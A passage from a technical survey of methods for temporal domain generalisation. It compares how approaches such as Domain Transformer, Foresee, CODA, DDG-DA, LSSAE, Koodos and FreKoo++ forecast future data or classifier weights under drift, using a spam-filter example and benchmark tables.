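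If the provider has labels for months $T-1$ and $T$, it can measure the step separately for each class. But labels often arrive late. If month $T$ has none, the provider has to look for a map that turns all the data from month $T-1$ into all the data from month $T$, which can fail badly when only one class moves.

Suppose good mail stays at $(0, 0)$ while spam moves from $(-0.5, 0)$ in month $T-1$ to $(0.5, 0)$ in month $T$. Without labels, the provider sees clouds at −0.5 and 0 in month $T-1$ and at 0 and 0.5 in month $T$. Adding 0.5 to every first coordinate reproduces the month $T$ clouds perfectly, but it moves spam onto good mail and good mail onto spam. Applying this map twice to the labelled mail from month $T-1$ puts "spam" at 0.5 and "good mail" at 1, so the new filter blocks everything below 0.75. But in month $T+1$ good mail is still at 0 and spam is at 1.5, so the filter gets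 almost every message wrong. The old filter from month $T-1$ would have had an error of about 50%.

This mistake is not visible in the generated messages, because they match the real ones for month $T$. A few labelled messages from that month would reveal it, since a filter trained on the mapped set would misclassify nearly all of them.

### Domain Transformer: a map learned without labels from the second period

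Schneider (2021), in *Domain Transformer*, learns such a map for images. The inputs are labelled images from one period and unlabelled images from the next, and the output is a set of labelled images for any later period. Training has four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder for each period. This is a pair of networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the image. The loss is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image.
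2. Train a Cycle-GAN, which learns one map from the first period's codes to the second's and another map back. Two further networks learn to tell translated codes from real ones, while the maps learn to produce codes that these networks can't tell apart. A cycle loss penalises any difference between a code and its copy after a round trip.
3. Encode each labelled image, translate its code and decode the result with the second period's decoder. The new image keeps the old label.
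4. Train one more network to turn each original image into its translated partner, again with a squared loss. Apply this network repeatedly to reach later periods.

The fourth step is needed because a translated code is useless without a decoder, and nobody can train a decoder for a period that has no images.

None of these losses depends on the classes. The cycle loss only requires the map to be reversible, and the wrong map in the example above is reversible. Schneider found that class switching was common in practice. For example, a rotated 1 can look like a 7, and in clothing images "pants" might become "shoes". Some runs also had mode collapse, in which many different images turn into nearly the same one. It shows up as many near-duplicates in the generated data.

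A change in class proportions also causes wrong labels, for the same reason that it makes feature alignment fail. If the share of spam rises from 32% to 90% and the generated samples match the new month exactly, at least 58% of them are spam labelled as good mail.

In the tests on handwritten digits, Schneider rotated the images by 45 degrees per period, enlarged them by a third, or split them across the middle and moved the halves apart. The table shows accuracy for the Domain Transformer, a Cycle-GAN trained directly on the images, and a classifier trained only on the original digits.

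| Change per period | Unlabelled period | One period later | Two periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 99.0% / 47.4% / 69.5% | 78.4% / 21.9% / 17.5% | 42.4% / 13.6% / 32.6% |
| Enlargement | 99.3% / 98.7% / 95.9% | 96.6% / 87.7% / 50.2% | 64.8% / 58.1% / 25.7% |
| Split | 99.1% / 98.9% / 77.3% | 94.8% / 97.6% / 41.8% | 71.7% / 85.1% / 25.8% |

These figures are the 25th percentile of 12 runs, which Schneider chose because training sometimes failed to converge. The comparison lacks an important baseline, a classifier adapted to the unlabelled period and then not updated again. For enlargement, this baseline might have done about as well as the forecast one period later, because the original classifier lost less than four points when it was one period out of date. For rotation, the original classifier lost 30 points, so the 78.4% probably reflects a real gain from extrapolating.

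Accuracy falls quickly with each further application. The network in the fourth step learned only from images of the first period, so its second application starts from images unlike any in its training data. By the third period, 4s were hard to tell from 9s, and enlarged digits faded instead of becoming thicker. A provider with a longer history can measure this loss of accuracy by starting from an old month, applying the map several times and comparing each result with the real data from the corresponding month.

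### Foresee: a map learned from labelled periods

With several labelled periods, the provider can use the labels to rule out a class swap. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Foresee What You Will Learn*, look for a map $\psi$ such that one classifier works on both the mapped examples from period $t$ and the real ones from period $t+1$. In the linear version, the rows of $X_t$ are examples, $y_t$ contains their labels as numbers, and $\psi$ is a matrix:

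$$\min_\psi \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert y_t - X_t \psi\, h_{t+1} \rVert^2, \qquad h_{t+1} = \arg\min_h \lVert y_{t+1} - X_{t+1} h \rVert^2$$

First, least squares gives a classifier $h_{t+1}$ for each later period. The map then has to move the earlier examples so that this classifier labels them correctly. A map that swapped the classes would have a very high loss.

Zeng and colleagues tried this on artificial data whose true boundary turned by 12 degrees per period. The matrix they learned corresponds to a turn of about 11.95 degrees, so applying it ten times would produce an error of only about half a degree. A simple map can therefore be applied repeatedly with little error if its form is right. However, a matrix for $d$ features has $d^2$ entries, and each pair of successive periods supplies only $d$ equations. Twelve months of mail give eleven such pairs, which are enough for at most eleven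 features.

For larger problems, the full method uses three networks. One extracts features, a second maps features to the next period by combining them with features from earlier periods, and a third classifies them. Training repeatedly simulates the step from one past period to the next. It starts from classifier parameters $\theta$ common to all periods and adjusts them on the mapped features with their old labels:

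$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{inner}}(\theta;\, \text{mapped features from } t)$$

The inner loss combines classification error with a penalty for changing the predictions too much. The outer loss is the error of $\theta_{t+1}$ on real data from period $t+1$, and reducing it trains all three networks. To prepare for period $T+1$, the provider maps the features once more and takes a few steps on the inner loss. The output consists of features rather than messages, so any other classifier trained on it must use the same feature extractor.

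In one test, Zeng and colleagues trained on digits rotated by 0 to 75 degrees in steps of 15 and tested on the next three angles. Foresee's accuracy was 92.3%, 77.0% and 55.8%, compared with 81.0%, 56.5% and 39.9% for the pooled classifier. The advantage over pooling was larger two and three steps ahead than one step ahead, even though the forecast got much worse. Gains were smaller on natural data, such as 94.9% against 90.3% on a set of portraits. The paper doesn't compare Foresee with the latest classifier.

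### ADAPT: why relabelling isn't enough

If the inputs stay the same and only the labelling rule changes, the provider could keep its old messages and relabel them. To choose the new labels, it would need a forecast of the decision boundary. A filter trained on those labels would at best recover the forecast boundary, so relabelling adds no information about next month beyond the forecast.

Relabelling is still useful for creating test data. Won and colleagues use it this way in ADAPT, where a drift simulator moves an artificial boundary and relabels real examples to match. A separate drift predictor fits weights that change by a constant amount $\delta$ per period, by minimising the total loss of the classifiers $w_0 + i\delta$ on the labelled data from each past period $i$. The predicted weights $\hat w$ are then the starting point for a small amount of labelling in the new period. ADAPT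 asks for labels on the examples that the classifier is least sure about and minimises

$$L(w) + \lambda \lVert w - \hat w \rVert^2$$

where $L$ is the loss on those new labels. ADAPT therefore needs some data from the target period, unlike a true forecast classifier.

In the 2018 tests, Won and colleagues added artificial drift to five standard data sets. On one about chess endgames, ADAPT needed an average of 23 labels to regain 95% of the previous period's best accuracy, compared with 40 when training started from the last classifier. ADAPT generally needed 20% to 60% fewer labels, although on one set it needed slightly more to reach the 95% level. The simulated drift was linear with a little noise, which is the kind the predictor assumes.

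### CODA: a simulator guided by forecast correlations

In *CODA*, Chang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) generate new rows for tables of data. They first trained a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, to predict the rows directly. The training compared predicted and real data one feature at a time, and a classifier trained on the network's output did worse than two existing methods. They concluded that the relations between features matter, so CODA forecasts those first.

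For each period, CODA computes a matrix $C_t$ of correlations between features. A recurrent network learns to predict each matrix from the earlier ones, with a loss that sums squared, absolute and cross-entropy differences, and produces a forecast $\hat C_{T+1}$. Then a generative model learns to imitate the last period's data while matching the forecast correlations:

$$L = L_{\text{imitate}}(S_T) + \lambda\, \lVert C_{\text{gen}} - \hat C_{T+1} \rVert_1$$

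Here $C_{\text{gen}}$ is the correlation matrix of the generated data. The output is an ordinary labelled table of any size.

A neural network trained on CODA's data had an error rate of 10.3% on records of electricity demand, less than half that of the latest or the pooled classifier. When Chang and colleagues trained the simulator without the forecast matrix, the error rose to 26.5%, about the same as the latest classifier's, so the whole gain on that data set came from the forecast. The generated data also worked for other kinds of classifier. The error stayed between 9.1% and 12.2% across nine combinations of the model used to tune the simulator and the model trained on its output.

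But correlations describe only part of a distribution. Adding a constant to a feature leaves its ordinary (Pearson) correlations unchanged. In the worked example where both classes move by $(1, 0)$, all the correlation matrices would therefore be identical, and a simulator guided by them would reproduce month $T$. Chang and colleagues prove that similar distributions have similar correlations, but guaranteeing good samples would require the converse, that similar correlations imply similar distributions, which is false. CODA did very well on rotating crescents, where the correlation between the two coordinates changes with the angle.

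### DDG-DA: choosing from the past

*DDG-DA* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) resamples past examples rather than inventing new ones. The method gives each past example a probability of selection, and the provider trains any model on the resulting sample. It calculates each probability from the similarities between the example's own short period and a series of recent periods, which show how the data have been changing.

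A network turns these similarities into probabilities, and it learns to do so by replaying the past. At each past date $t$, it weights the data available then, and a simple linear model fits the weighted data. With the weights on the diagonal of a matrix $Q_t$, that model has the closed form

$$\phi_t = (X_t^\top Q_t X_t)^{-1} X_t^\top Q_t\, y_t$$

The loss is the squared error of $\phi_t$ on the data that came next. Because the formula is differentiable, training can adjust the network to produce weights that would have given better predictions.

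Li and colleagues tested DDG-DA on about 4,000 Chinese stocks, training it on forecasts for 2011 to 2015 and testing it on 2016 to 2020. With boosted decision trees, the rank correlation between predicted and actual returns was 0.131 for DDG-DA, 0.118 for equal weights and 0.123 for weights that decay with age. On electricity load, DDG-DA's average error was 14% lower than that of equal weights. Its advantage over decaying weights depended on the model. With one recurrent network, the rank correlation on the stocks was almost the same for DDG-DA (0.1183) and decaying weights (0.1182).

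DDG-DA is most promising when old conditions return. At the start of a market crash in early 2016, it gave more weight to earlier periods of falling prices than to more recent data. It can't follow a trend beyond past values, because its weights, unlike EDD's, are never negative. DDG-DA also had no reliable advantage over simpler methods on four streams that Li and colleagues created, in which the rule changed abruptly and at random.

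### LSSAE: separating what stays from what changes

Latent-state models learn hidden codes for the data and forecast only the codes that change. LSSAE, the model in *Generalizing to Evolving Domains with Latent Structure-Aware Sequential Autoencoder*, learns three codes. The code $c$ holds content that stays the same over time, $w_t$ describes how inputs look in period $t$, and $v_t$ describes changes in the labels, such as shifts in class proportions. In spam email, $c$ might represent a request for money and $w_t$ the current spelling.

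The inputs are labelled data from all source periods. Recurrent networks predict the next $w$ and $v$ from earlier ones, a decoder rebuilds the input from $c$ and $w_t$, and a classifier predicts the label from $c$ and $v_t$. Training maximises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x_t \mid c, w_t) + \log p(y_t \mid c, v_t)\big] - \text{penalties}$$

The penalties keep the codes inferred from the data close to the predicted ones. Another constraint limits how fast $w_t$ and $v_t$ can change, because otherwise they tend to absorb information that belongs in $c$. After training, the provider can predict $v_{T+1}$ to get a classifier, or predict $w_{T+1}$ and decode it to get artificial inputs.

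The model assumes that the inputs and labels change independently of each other. That is doubtful for spam, because a new scam can bring in new words and raise the share of spam in the same week.

The table shows error rates from Yu and colleagues' 2026 comparison, which included LSSAE and Foresee, and adds CODA's own results. Chang and colleagues list the same baseline scores, so the rows are roughly comparable.

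| Method | Rotating crescents | Rotating digits | Electricity demand | News popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled classifier | 22.4% | 18.6% | 23.0% | 33.8% |
| Latest classifier | 14.9% | 17.2% | 25.8% | 36.0% |
| Latest classifier, updated each period | 16.7% | 10.1% | 27.3% | 34.0% |
| LSSAE | 9.9% | 9.8% | 16.1% | 38.8% |
| Foresee | 9.7% | 7.6% | 12.8% | 34.0% |
| CODA | 2.3% | not tested | 10.3% | 36.5% |
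| FreKoo++ | 0.9% | 5.5% | 10.1% | 31.1% |

The sample-generating methods and LSSAE do much better than the simple baselines on the crescents and on electricity demand. On the digits, LSSAE does only slightly better than a continually updated classifier. On the news data, where drift is weak, none of the three beats the pooled classifier. FreKoo++, which forecasts the classifier's parameters, has the lowest error in every column, but the difference between it and CODA on electricity is too small to mean much.

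### Classes and words that did not exist before

Generating samples doesn't solve the problem of new spellings that limits EDD. DDG-DA can only select messages that someone has already sent. CODA's tables have a fixed set of columns, so a word without a column can't appear in them. Foresee and the Domain Transformer copy each label from an old example, so they can never produce a new class.

A new class in the unlabelled period can corrupt the Domain Transformer's output. If a fifth of the mail in month $T$ is a new kind of scam, a map that matches that month's distribution exactly has to turn a fifth of the old messages into copies of that scam. Each copy keeps the original message's label, so some of the copies will be labelled as good mail.

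In the other methods, the generated messages look like plausible mail even when a class or word is missing, so the gap is not visible in the generated set. The provider can find it by generating messages for a past month and checking how many of that month's real messages contain unknown words or have no close match among the generated ones. The gap can be large for word counts. Kumagai and Iwata's spam data, for example, contained many new words.

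## Forecasting the classifier's parameters

The provider can also forecast the filter itself, without generating artificial mail. Filters fitted to months 1 to $T$ show how the decision boundary has moved, and the forecast continues that movement into month $T+1$. A new word is still a problem because it has no past weights to extrapolate. But the forecast can ignore any change in the mail that doesn't move the boundary.

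### One weight per word

Kumagai and Iwata use logistic regression, which multiplies each word count by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$P_t(\text{spam} \mid x) = \sigma(w_t^\top x), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

The weights $w_t$ differ from month to month, and a time-series model called a vector autoregression links them. In its general form, the weight of every word can depend on the past weights of all the others. For 15,000 words, that would take 225 million coefficients for each month of history. Kumagai and Iwata let each weight depend only on its own past, over the last $m$ periods:

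$$w_{t,i} = a_{0,i} + \sum_{k=1}^{m} a_{k,i}\, w_{t-k,i} + \varepsilon_{t,i}$$

Several simple forecasts are special cases. With $m = 1$, $a_1 = 1$ and $a_0 = 0$, the forecast is the latest classifier. A non-zero $a_0$ adds a constant monthly step. With $m = 2$ and coefficients of 2 and −1, the forecast continues a straight line through the last two values.

### A boundary that turns 18 degrees per period

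Suppose a message has two features and a straight line through the origin separates spam from good mail. The line turns 18 degrees per period, so the weights are $w_t = (\cos 18t°, \sin 18t°)$. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, a filter whose boundary is off by $\theta$ degrees misclassifies a fraction $\theta/180$ of them.

Straight-line extrapolation forecasts the weights by adding their most recent change once for each period ahead. With angles measured from the last boundary, the last two weight vectors are $(0.951, -0.309)$ and $(1, 0)$, so the change is $(0.049, 0.309)$ and the forecast for the next period is $(1.049, 0.309)$. This vector is at an angle of 16.4 degrees, which is 1.6 degrees less than the true angle of 18 degrees.

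| Periods ahead | Latest classifier: angle missed (error) | Straight line: angle missed (error) | Learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18° (10%) | 1.6° (0.9%) | exact |
| 3 | 54° (30%) | 15° (8%) | exact |
| 5 | 90° (50%) | 39° (22%) | exact |
| 10 | 180° (100%) | 116° (64%) | exact |

The straight line forecasts the weights well for one period and badly after that, because the weights move along a circle. The forecast never turns by more than 81 degrees, however far ahead we extrapolate.

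A model that learns the rotation makes no error. It doesn't even need to link the two weights, since each of them follows

$$w_{t+1,i} = 2\cos(18°)\, w_{t,i} - w_{t-1,i} \approx 1.902\, w_{t,i} - w_{t-1,i}$$

The forecast differs from the straight line only in using a coefficient of 1.902 instead of 2. If the coefficient were 1.92, the forecast would be off by 0.3 degrees after one period but by 9.5 after five, so long forecasts require very accurate coefficients.

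The recurrence also explains Kumagai and Iwata's results on their artificial data. A model with one lag can't produce a rotation when each weight depends only on its own past, and on the slow version of the data, which turns 9 degrees per period, the scores rose as they added lags. The forecast did better on the fast version, which turns 90 degrees per period, probably because its training periods contain more than two full turns, while those of the slow version contain less than a quarter of one.

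### Learning the weights and their movement together

Kumagai and Iwata fit the model in two ways. The two-step version first fits the filters one after another, with a penalty that keeps each month's weights close to those of the month before. It then fits the autoregression to these weights as if they were exact, so any errors in the filters carry over into the forecast. In the rotating example, if each fitted boundary has an independent error of 5 degrees, the next forecast is off by about 10 degrees, even with the right coefficients.

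The one-step version fits all the weights, coefficients and noise levels together, so data from all months help to correct each month's weights. The exact Bayesian answer would be a joint distribution over these quantities, which has no closed form. Kumagai and Iwata approximate it by variational inference. They restrict the search to simpler distributions, in which the quantities are independent of one another, and improve the approximation in rounds by raising a lower bound on the probability of the observed data. The logistic function prevents them from computing this bound in closed form, so they replace it with a simpler function that never exceeds it, and adjust that function in each round to bring it closer to the logistic function.

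Kumagai and Iwata tested both versions on two real-world data sets. The electricity data set contains 27,549 examples with eight features. They divided it into two-week periods, trained on 29 periods and tested on the next ten. The chess data set contains only 503 games, which they divided into periods of 20 games, using 15 periods for training and ten for testing.

| Data (AUC) | One-step | Two-step | Pooled | Updated each period | Latest |
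|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rotation | 0.967 | 0.942 | 0.512 | 0.632 | 0.930 |
| Fast rotation | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.400 | 0.407 | 0.459 |
| Electricity demand | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.915 | 0.904 | 0.898 |
| Chess | 0.852 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.837 | 0.834 |

On electricity, the forecast beat the pooled classifier by one point, and it beat every baseline in nine of the ten test periods. On chess, the average gain over the pooled classifier was negligible. The forecast led for the first four periods, and after that the methods differed little. Kumagai and Iwata chose the baselines' penalty strength using scores on the test periods, which favours the baselines, so the real gains may be slightly larger. In a further test on electricity with fewer examples per period, the one-step version did better than the two-step one.

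The early lead on chess suggests a modest use for these forecasts. In an interview in NTT's *Research on Transfer Learning to Give AI the Same Versatility and Skill* (2021), Kumagai says that long-range prediction may be difficult, but forecasts could reduce costs by slightly lengthening the time between updates. He says the main challenge is validation, because no data exist to check a forecast against.

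### Curved paths and uncertain forecasts

*Learning Non-Linear Dynamics of Decision Boundaries for Maintaining Classification Performance* (Kumagai and Iwata, 2017) replaces the linear rule with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, usually one in which similar inputs give similar outputs. It can fit a curved path without a formula for the curve, and it returns a variance with each prediction. Kumagai and Iwata report that the method was effective on artificial and natural data.

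This flexibility has a drawback in extrapolation. With the common bell-shaped kernel, predictions return to a preset average as the input moves away from the observed ones. A single observation contributes only 14% of its value at a distance of two kernel widths. The provider therefore still has to choose a kernel or an average that continues the expected pattern.

The 2017 method also lets uncertainty about the movement affect the classification. Suppose the forecast weights give a message a total score of 3, which corresponds to a 95% probability of spam. If the score has a standard deviation $s$, averaging over its possible values gives approximately

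$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{3}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

This is 93% for $s = 1$ and 87% for $s = 2$. If the score takes an independent random step of size 1 each month, $s$ is 1 for a forecast one month ahead and 2 for a forecast four months ahead. Under the earlier 91% threshold, which applies when wrongly blocking a message is worse than wrongly delivering one, the provider should block this message next month but deliver an identical one four months from now. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the uncertainty doesn't change any decision.

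### Why a neural network's weights are harder to forecast

Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so months with similar data produce similar weights. But two training runs of a neural network on the same data can produce the same classifier with very different weights.

For example, take the earlier rule that messages of unusual length, with $|x| > 1$, are spam in every month. A network with two hidden units can represent it exactly by blocking a message when

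$$\max(0, ux) + \max(0, vx) - 1 > 0$$

with $u = 1$ and $v = -1$. It can also do so with $u = -1$ and $v = 1$, since swapping the two units changes nothing. If training finds the first solution in month $T-1$ and the second in month $T$, the weights seem to have moved a long way, although the rule hasn't changed. Straight-line extrapolation gives $u = -3$ and $v = 3$, and the new filter blocks every message with $|x| > 1/3$. If lengths follow $N(0,1)$, its error is 42%. Averaging the two solutions gives $u = v = 0$, a filter that never blocks anything and has an error of 32%. The latest classifier makes no mistakes.

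The number of equivalent solutions grows very quickly with the size of the network. A network with two hidden layers of 50 units, the size that Yu and colleagues use for the rotating crescents, has about $10^{129}$ equivalent orderings of its units. With this kind of unit, multiplying the weights going into a unit by ten and dividing those coming out by ten also leaves the output unchanged. The weights of separately trained networks may therefore show no trend, even when the data change smoothly.

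Starting each month's training from the previous month's solution reduces the problem, because a small change in the data then usually causes only a small change in the weights, and the units keep their places. Kumagai and Iwata's two-step version goes further and penalises the distance from the previous weights. But too strong a penalty makes the weights lag. Suppose each fitted weight ends up halfway between last month's fitted weight and this month's best value. Under a steady trend it is then one month behind, and extrapolating it one month ahead only reaches the value that was already right in month $T$. (A later section describes a large test of extrapolating saved weights.)

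### Gradient interpolation: one network for all dates

In *Training for the Future*, Nasery, Thakur and colleagues (2021) train one network $F(x, t)$ that takes the time as an input, instead of a sequence of separate networks, so there is nothing to match across months. Hidden units respond differently on either side of a threshold, which is fixed in an ordinary network. Here, small extra networks change both the threshold and the response below it as time passes.

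A time input alone doesn't guarantee a sensible forecast. Suppose the best weight for a word is 1, 2 and 3 in months 1 to 3. The line $w(t) = t$ fits these values, but so does

$$w(t) = t + (t-1)(t-2)(t-3)$$

which predicts 10 instead of 4 for month 4. Gradient interpolation adds a loss that penalises the second curve:

$$\ell\big(y, F(x,t)\big) + \lambda \max_{|\delta| < \Delta} \ell\Big(y,\; F(x, t-\delta) + \delta\, \frac{\partial F(x, t-\delta)}{\partial t}\Big)$$

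The first term is the usual loss on an example from time $t$. For the second, we take the network's output at a nearby time $t - \delta$, follow its slope in a straight line to $t$, and compare the result with the true label. During training, we search the window $\Delta$ for the $\delta$ that makes this loss largest. In the example, the slope of the second curve at month 2 is 0, so following it to month 3 gives 2 instead of 3. Following the slope at month 3 back to month 2 gives 0 instead of 2. For the straight line, following the slope gives the correct value each time.

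A plain penalty on $\partial F/\partial t$ would also discourage the second curve, but it would flatten the straight line. Nasery and colleagues compare this penalty with gradient interpolation on an artificial task with yes-or-no features. One feature agrees with the label 60%, 70% and 80% of the time in three training periods, and 90% in the test period. Another always agrees 60% of the time. Each of the rest is almost perfect in one period and useless in all others. A time-aware network with ordinary training relied on these short-lived features and scored 99% in training but 49.5% in the test. The plain slope penalty gave a test score of 47.4%. Gradient interpolation gave 70.9%, a large improvement, though a classifier that used only the rising feature would have scored 90%.

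On the benchmark data, much of the gain came from the time-aware network rather than the new loss, gradient interpolation. Making the network time-aware reduced the pooled classifier's error on the rotating crescents from 22.4% to 4.1%, and adding the loss reduced it to 3.5%. On electricity, the error fell from 23.0% to 18.5% and then to 16.9%. The loss mattered more on rotated digits, where the error fell from 18.6% to 10.3% and then to 7.7%. The method assumes that the output is nearly linear in time over the window, which suits Nasery and colleagues' aim of classifying data from the near future between regular retrainings.

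### DRAIN: a network that writes another network's weights

Bai and colleagues object that gradient interpolation changes only the hidden units' responses over time and leaves all other parameters fixed. In their method, DRAIN, a recurrent network generates a full set of weights for each period. It works through the source periods in order:

1. The recurrent network combines its memory with a compressed version of the previous weights and produces a hidden state.
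2. A decoder turns this state into weights $\omega_s$ for the classifier of period $s$.
3. Training adjusts the recurrent network, the decoder and the encoder that compresses the weights, to reduce the classifier's error on that period's data, $\sum_i \ell\big(g_{\omega_s}(x_i), y_i\big)$.
4. The encoder compresses $\omega_s$ for the next period.

After period $T$, one more pass through the first two steps gives the weights for $T+1$. The loss depends on the classifier's predictions, so the generator doesn't have to reproduce the weights of separately trained networks and can produce any of the equivalent sets of weights. DRAIN also adds a multiple of the weights from the last few periods to each new set. This "skip connection" keeps each generated network similar to the ones before it.

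Removing the skip connection raised the error from 3.2% to 7.1% on the crescents and from 7.5% to 10.3% on the digits. The digits result is no better than the 10.1% error of a classifier updated period by period without forecasting.

Bai and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that DRAIN has a lower error than an updated classifier, which has a lower error than the pooled one. Their results don't always follow this order. On the news data, the pooled classifier had the lowest error of all the methods and DRAIN had the highest. On the electricity data, DRAIN had the lowest error, but the pooled classifier beat the updated one. The theorem assumes that the weights drift in a particular way, which may not hold for natural data.

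The decoder's size is another limit. If its last hidden layer has 100 units, the decoder needs about 100 parameters for every weight it generates. Bai and colleagues suggest generating only the last few layers of a large classifier. For large pretrained models, researchers forecast low-rank updates or merge saved versions, as the next section explains.

### Koodos: irregular dates and growing errors

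DRAIN moves one step at a time and doesn't account for the length of the step. Cai, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Temporal Domain Generalization*, treat time as continuous, so that the source periods can fall on any dates. Their method, Koodos, compresses the classifier's weights $\theta$ into a short vector $z = \varphi(\theta)$ that follows a linear equation:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = Kz, \qquad \text{so} \qquad z(t) = e^{K(t - s)}\, z(s)$$

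In the rotating example, the matrix $K$ describes a turn of 18 degrees per period, so it gives a turn of 45 degrees for a gap of two and a half periods. No compression is necessary there. For a neural network, an encoder $\varphi$ has to convert the weights into a description that changes just as simply over time, and a decoder $\varphi^{-1}$ has to convert that description back into weights.

Koodos learns the weights $\theta_i$ for every source period $t_i$ together with the encoder, the decoder and $K$. Let $\theta_{j \to i} = \varphi^{-1}\big(e^{K(t_i - t_j)}\varphi(\theta_j)\big)$ be the forecast of period $i$ from an earlier period $j$, and let $L_i(\theta)$ be the classification loss on period $i$. Training minimises

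$$\alpha \sum_i L_i(\theta_i) + \alpha \sum_{j \le i} L_i(\theta_{j \to i}) + \beta \sum_{j \le i} \lVert \theta_i - \theta_{j \to i} \rVert$$

plus two terms that keep the decoder accurate and the compressed vectors close to the linear equation. The first sum requires good classifiers for the past, and the second requires forecasts that also classify well. The third requires the fitted weights to agree with the forecasts. This helps with the equivalent solutions, because training prefers the ones that lie on a predictable path.

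Cai and colleagues also offer a proof that if $P_t(y \mid x)$ changes continuously, so do the classifier's weights. The proof assumes that any small change in the classifier corresponds to exactly one change in its weights. The rescaling described above breaks this assumption, since it changes the weights without changing the classifier. A smooth path through the weights may exist, but the theorem does not guarantee that training will follow it.

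The eigenvalues of $K$ show how a forecast will behave far ahead. Their imaginary parts give the speed of rotation, and their real parts give growth or decay. Even a real part of 0.02 per second doubles the corresponding component of $z$ in 35 seconds and multiplies it by 5.5 in 85. On crescents that turn 18 degrees per second, some eigenvalues of the learned matrix had positive real parts. The forecast worked throughout the test periods but left its regular path when Cai and colleagues extended it to 35 seconds ahead.

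They fixed this by setting $K = B - B^\top$ and learning $B$. All eigenvalues of such a matrix are purely imaginary, so $z$ can rotate but its length stays constant. This version showed no loss of accuracy 85 seconds ahead. It works because the crescents rotate forever. The provider would need a similar reason to expect a cycle in its mail before using this constraint.

### FreKoo and FreKoo++: extrapolating only what lasts

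Some of the month-to-month movement in the weights is noise from limited data. FreKoo, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to remove this noise before extrapolating. It applies a Fourier transform to the sequence of weights, which breaks it down into waves of different frequencies, and keeps the strongest waves as the predictable part. Yu and colleagues expect trends and long cycles to dominate these, so they call this part low-frequency, although the selection is by strength. FreKoo then forecasts

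$$\hat\theta_{t+1} = \varphi^{-1}\big(K\varphi_{\text{low}}(\theta_{t,\text{low}}) + \varphi_{\text{high}}(\theta_{t,\text{high}})\big)$$

A linear rule $K$ forecasts the slow part, and the fast part keeps its last value. The training loss also penalises changes in the fast part from one period to the next. The Fourier transform requires equally spaced periods, and the provider must choose in advance how much of the total strength to keep.

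FreKoo++, published in August 2026, removes both restrictions. It describes the compressed weights directly as a sum of waves that can grow or fade:

$$\tilde z(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\sigma_k t}\big[b_k \cos(\omega_k t) - c_k \sin(\omega_k t)\big]$$

Here $K$ is the number of waves. For each wave, FreKoo++ learns the frequency $\omega_k$, the growth rate $\sigma_k$ and the vectors $b_k$ and $c_k$. It also learns a gate between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 for low-frequency waves that fade slowly or not at all. To forecast the parameters at date $t_s$, it evaluates the gated part of the sum at $t_s$ and the rest at $t_T$, so short-lived movements stay at their last value. Training applies the same rule to each pair of successive source periods.

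One penalty discourages growth in the lasting waves. Yu and colleagues prove that if no wave grows, the error in the lasting part increases at most in proportion to the horizon. In the rotating example, if the learned speed is off by 1 degree per period, the boundary is off by 15 degrees after 15 periods, an error of about 8%. Another penalty reduces the strength of the short-lived waves and pushes the gates apart. Removing this second penalty raised the error on irregularly timed crescents from 1.3% to 6.7%, while removing the growth penalty raised it to 2.5%.

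When Yu and colleagues set all growth rates to zero, the error on these crescents rose to 9.7%. This is hard to explain, because data that turn at constant speed shouldn't need growth or decay, and Koodos became more stable under a similar restriction. Yu and colleagues conclude that growth and decay are as important as frequency. Another explanation may be that the gates work less well without growth and decay, since the growth rate helps determine which waves FreKoo++ extrapolates.

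The formula also has no term for a linear trend. It can only approximate one with a very slow wave or a slow exponential, which eventually bends away from the straight line.

### How the methods compare

Yu and colleagues tested FreKoo++ on data with irregular dates and data with regular periods. The irregular data include crescents and digits that turn 18 degrees per unit of time. They also include school yearbook portraits from 1930 to 2013, which the classifier labels by gender, and tweets from flu seasons between 2010 and 2014, which it uses to predict the risk of influenza. Each test covers 12 to 15 future periods.

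| Irregular dates | Crescents (error) | Digits (error) | Yearbook (error) | Tweets (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled classifier | 13.5% | 6.6% | 8.6% | 0.54 |
| Latest classifier | 55.7% | 74.2% | 11.3% | 0.54 |
| DRAIN | 53.2% | 59.1% | 10.5% | 0.57 |
| Koodos | 2.8% | 4.6% | 6.6% | 0.71 |
| FreKoo++ | 1.3% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 0.72 |

The latest classifier did worse than chance on the crescents because they rotate about three quarters of a turn over the test periods. A linear boundary kept fixed over that range would be wrong about 60% of the time on average. DRAIN did little better, since it cannot handle the gaps and learns to forecast only one step ahead. The pooled classifier beat DRAIN on everything except the tweets.

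Koodos and FreKoo++ clearly outperformed the pooled classifier on yearbook portraits and tweets. The difference between the two is less certain. FreKoo++'s error on the portraits was 1.2 points lower than Koodos's, but Koodos's error varied by about as much, 1.3 points, between training runs.

With regular periods, every test has a single target period, the one right after the training data:

| Regular periods (error) | Crescents | Digits | Electricity demand | News popularity |
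|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled classifier | 22.4% | 18.6% | 23.0% | 33.8% |
| Gradient interpolation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 16.9% | 36.4% |
| DRAIN | 3.2% | 7.5% | 12.7% | 38.3% |
| Koodos | 1.3% | 7.0% | not reported | 33.5% |
| FreKoo | 1.0% | 6.9% | 9.2% | 32.3% |
| FreKoo++ | 0.9% | 5.5% | 10.1% | 31.1% |

Nasery and colleagues' preprint reports an error of 34.9% for gradient interpolation on the news data, not 36.4%, but the pooled classifier has a lower error than either figure.

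Some gaps in this table are too small to matter. The crescents have 180 points per period, so Koodos and FreKoo++ differ by less than one misclassified point on average. An electricity period has about 940 examples, so an error rate near 10% has a standard error of about one percentage point, and FreKoo's lead over FreKoo++ is no larger than that. Repeating the training with different random seeds doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because every run is tested on the same two weeks of electricity demand.

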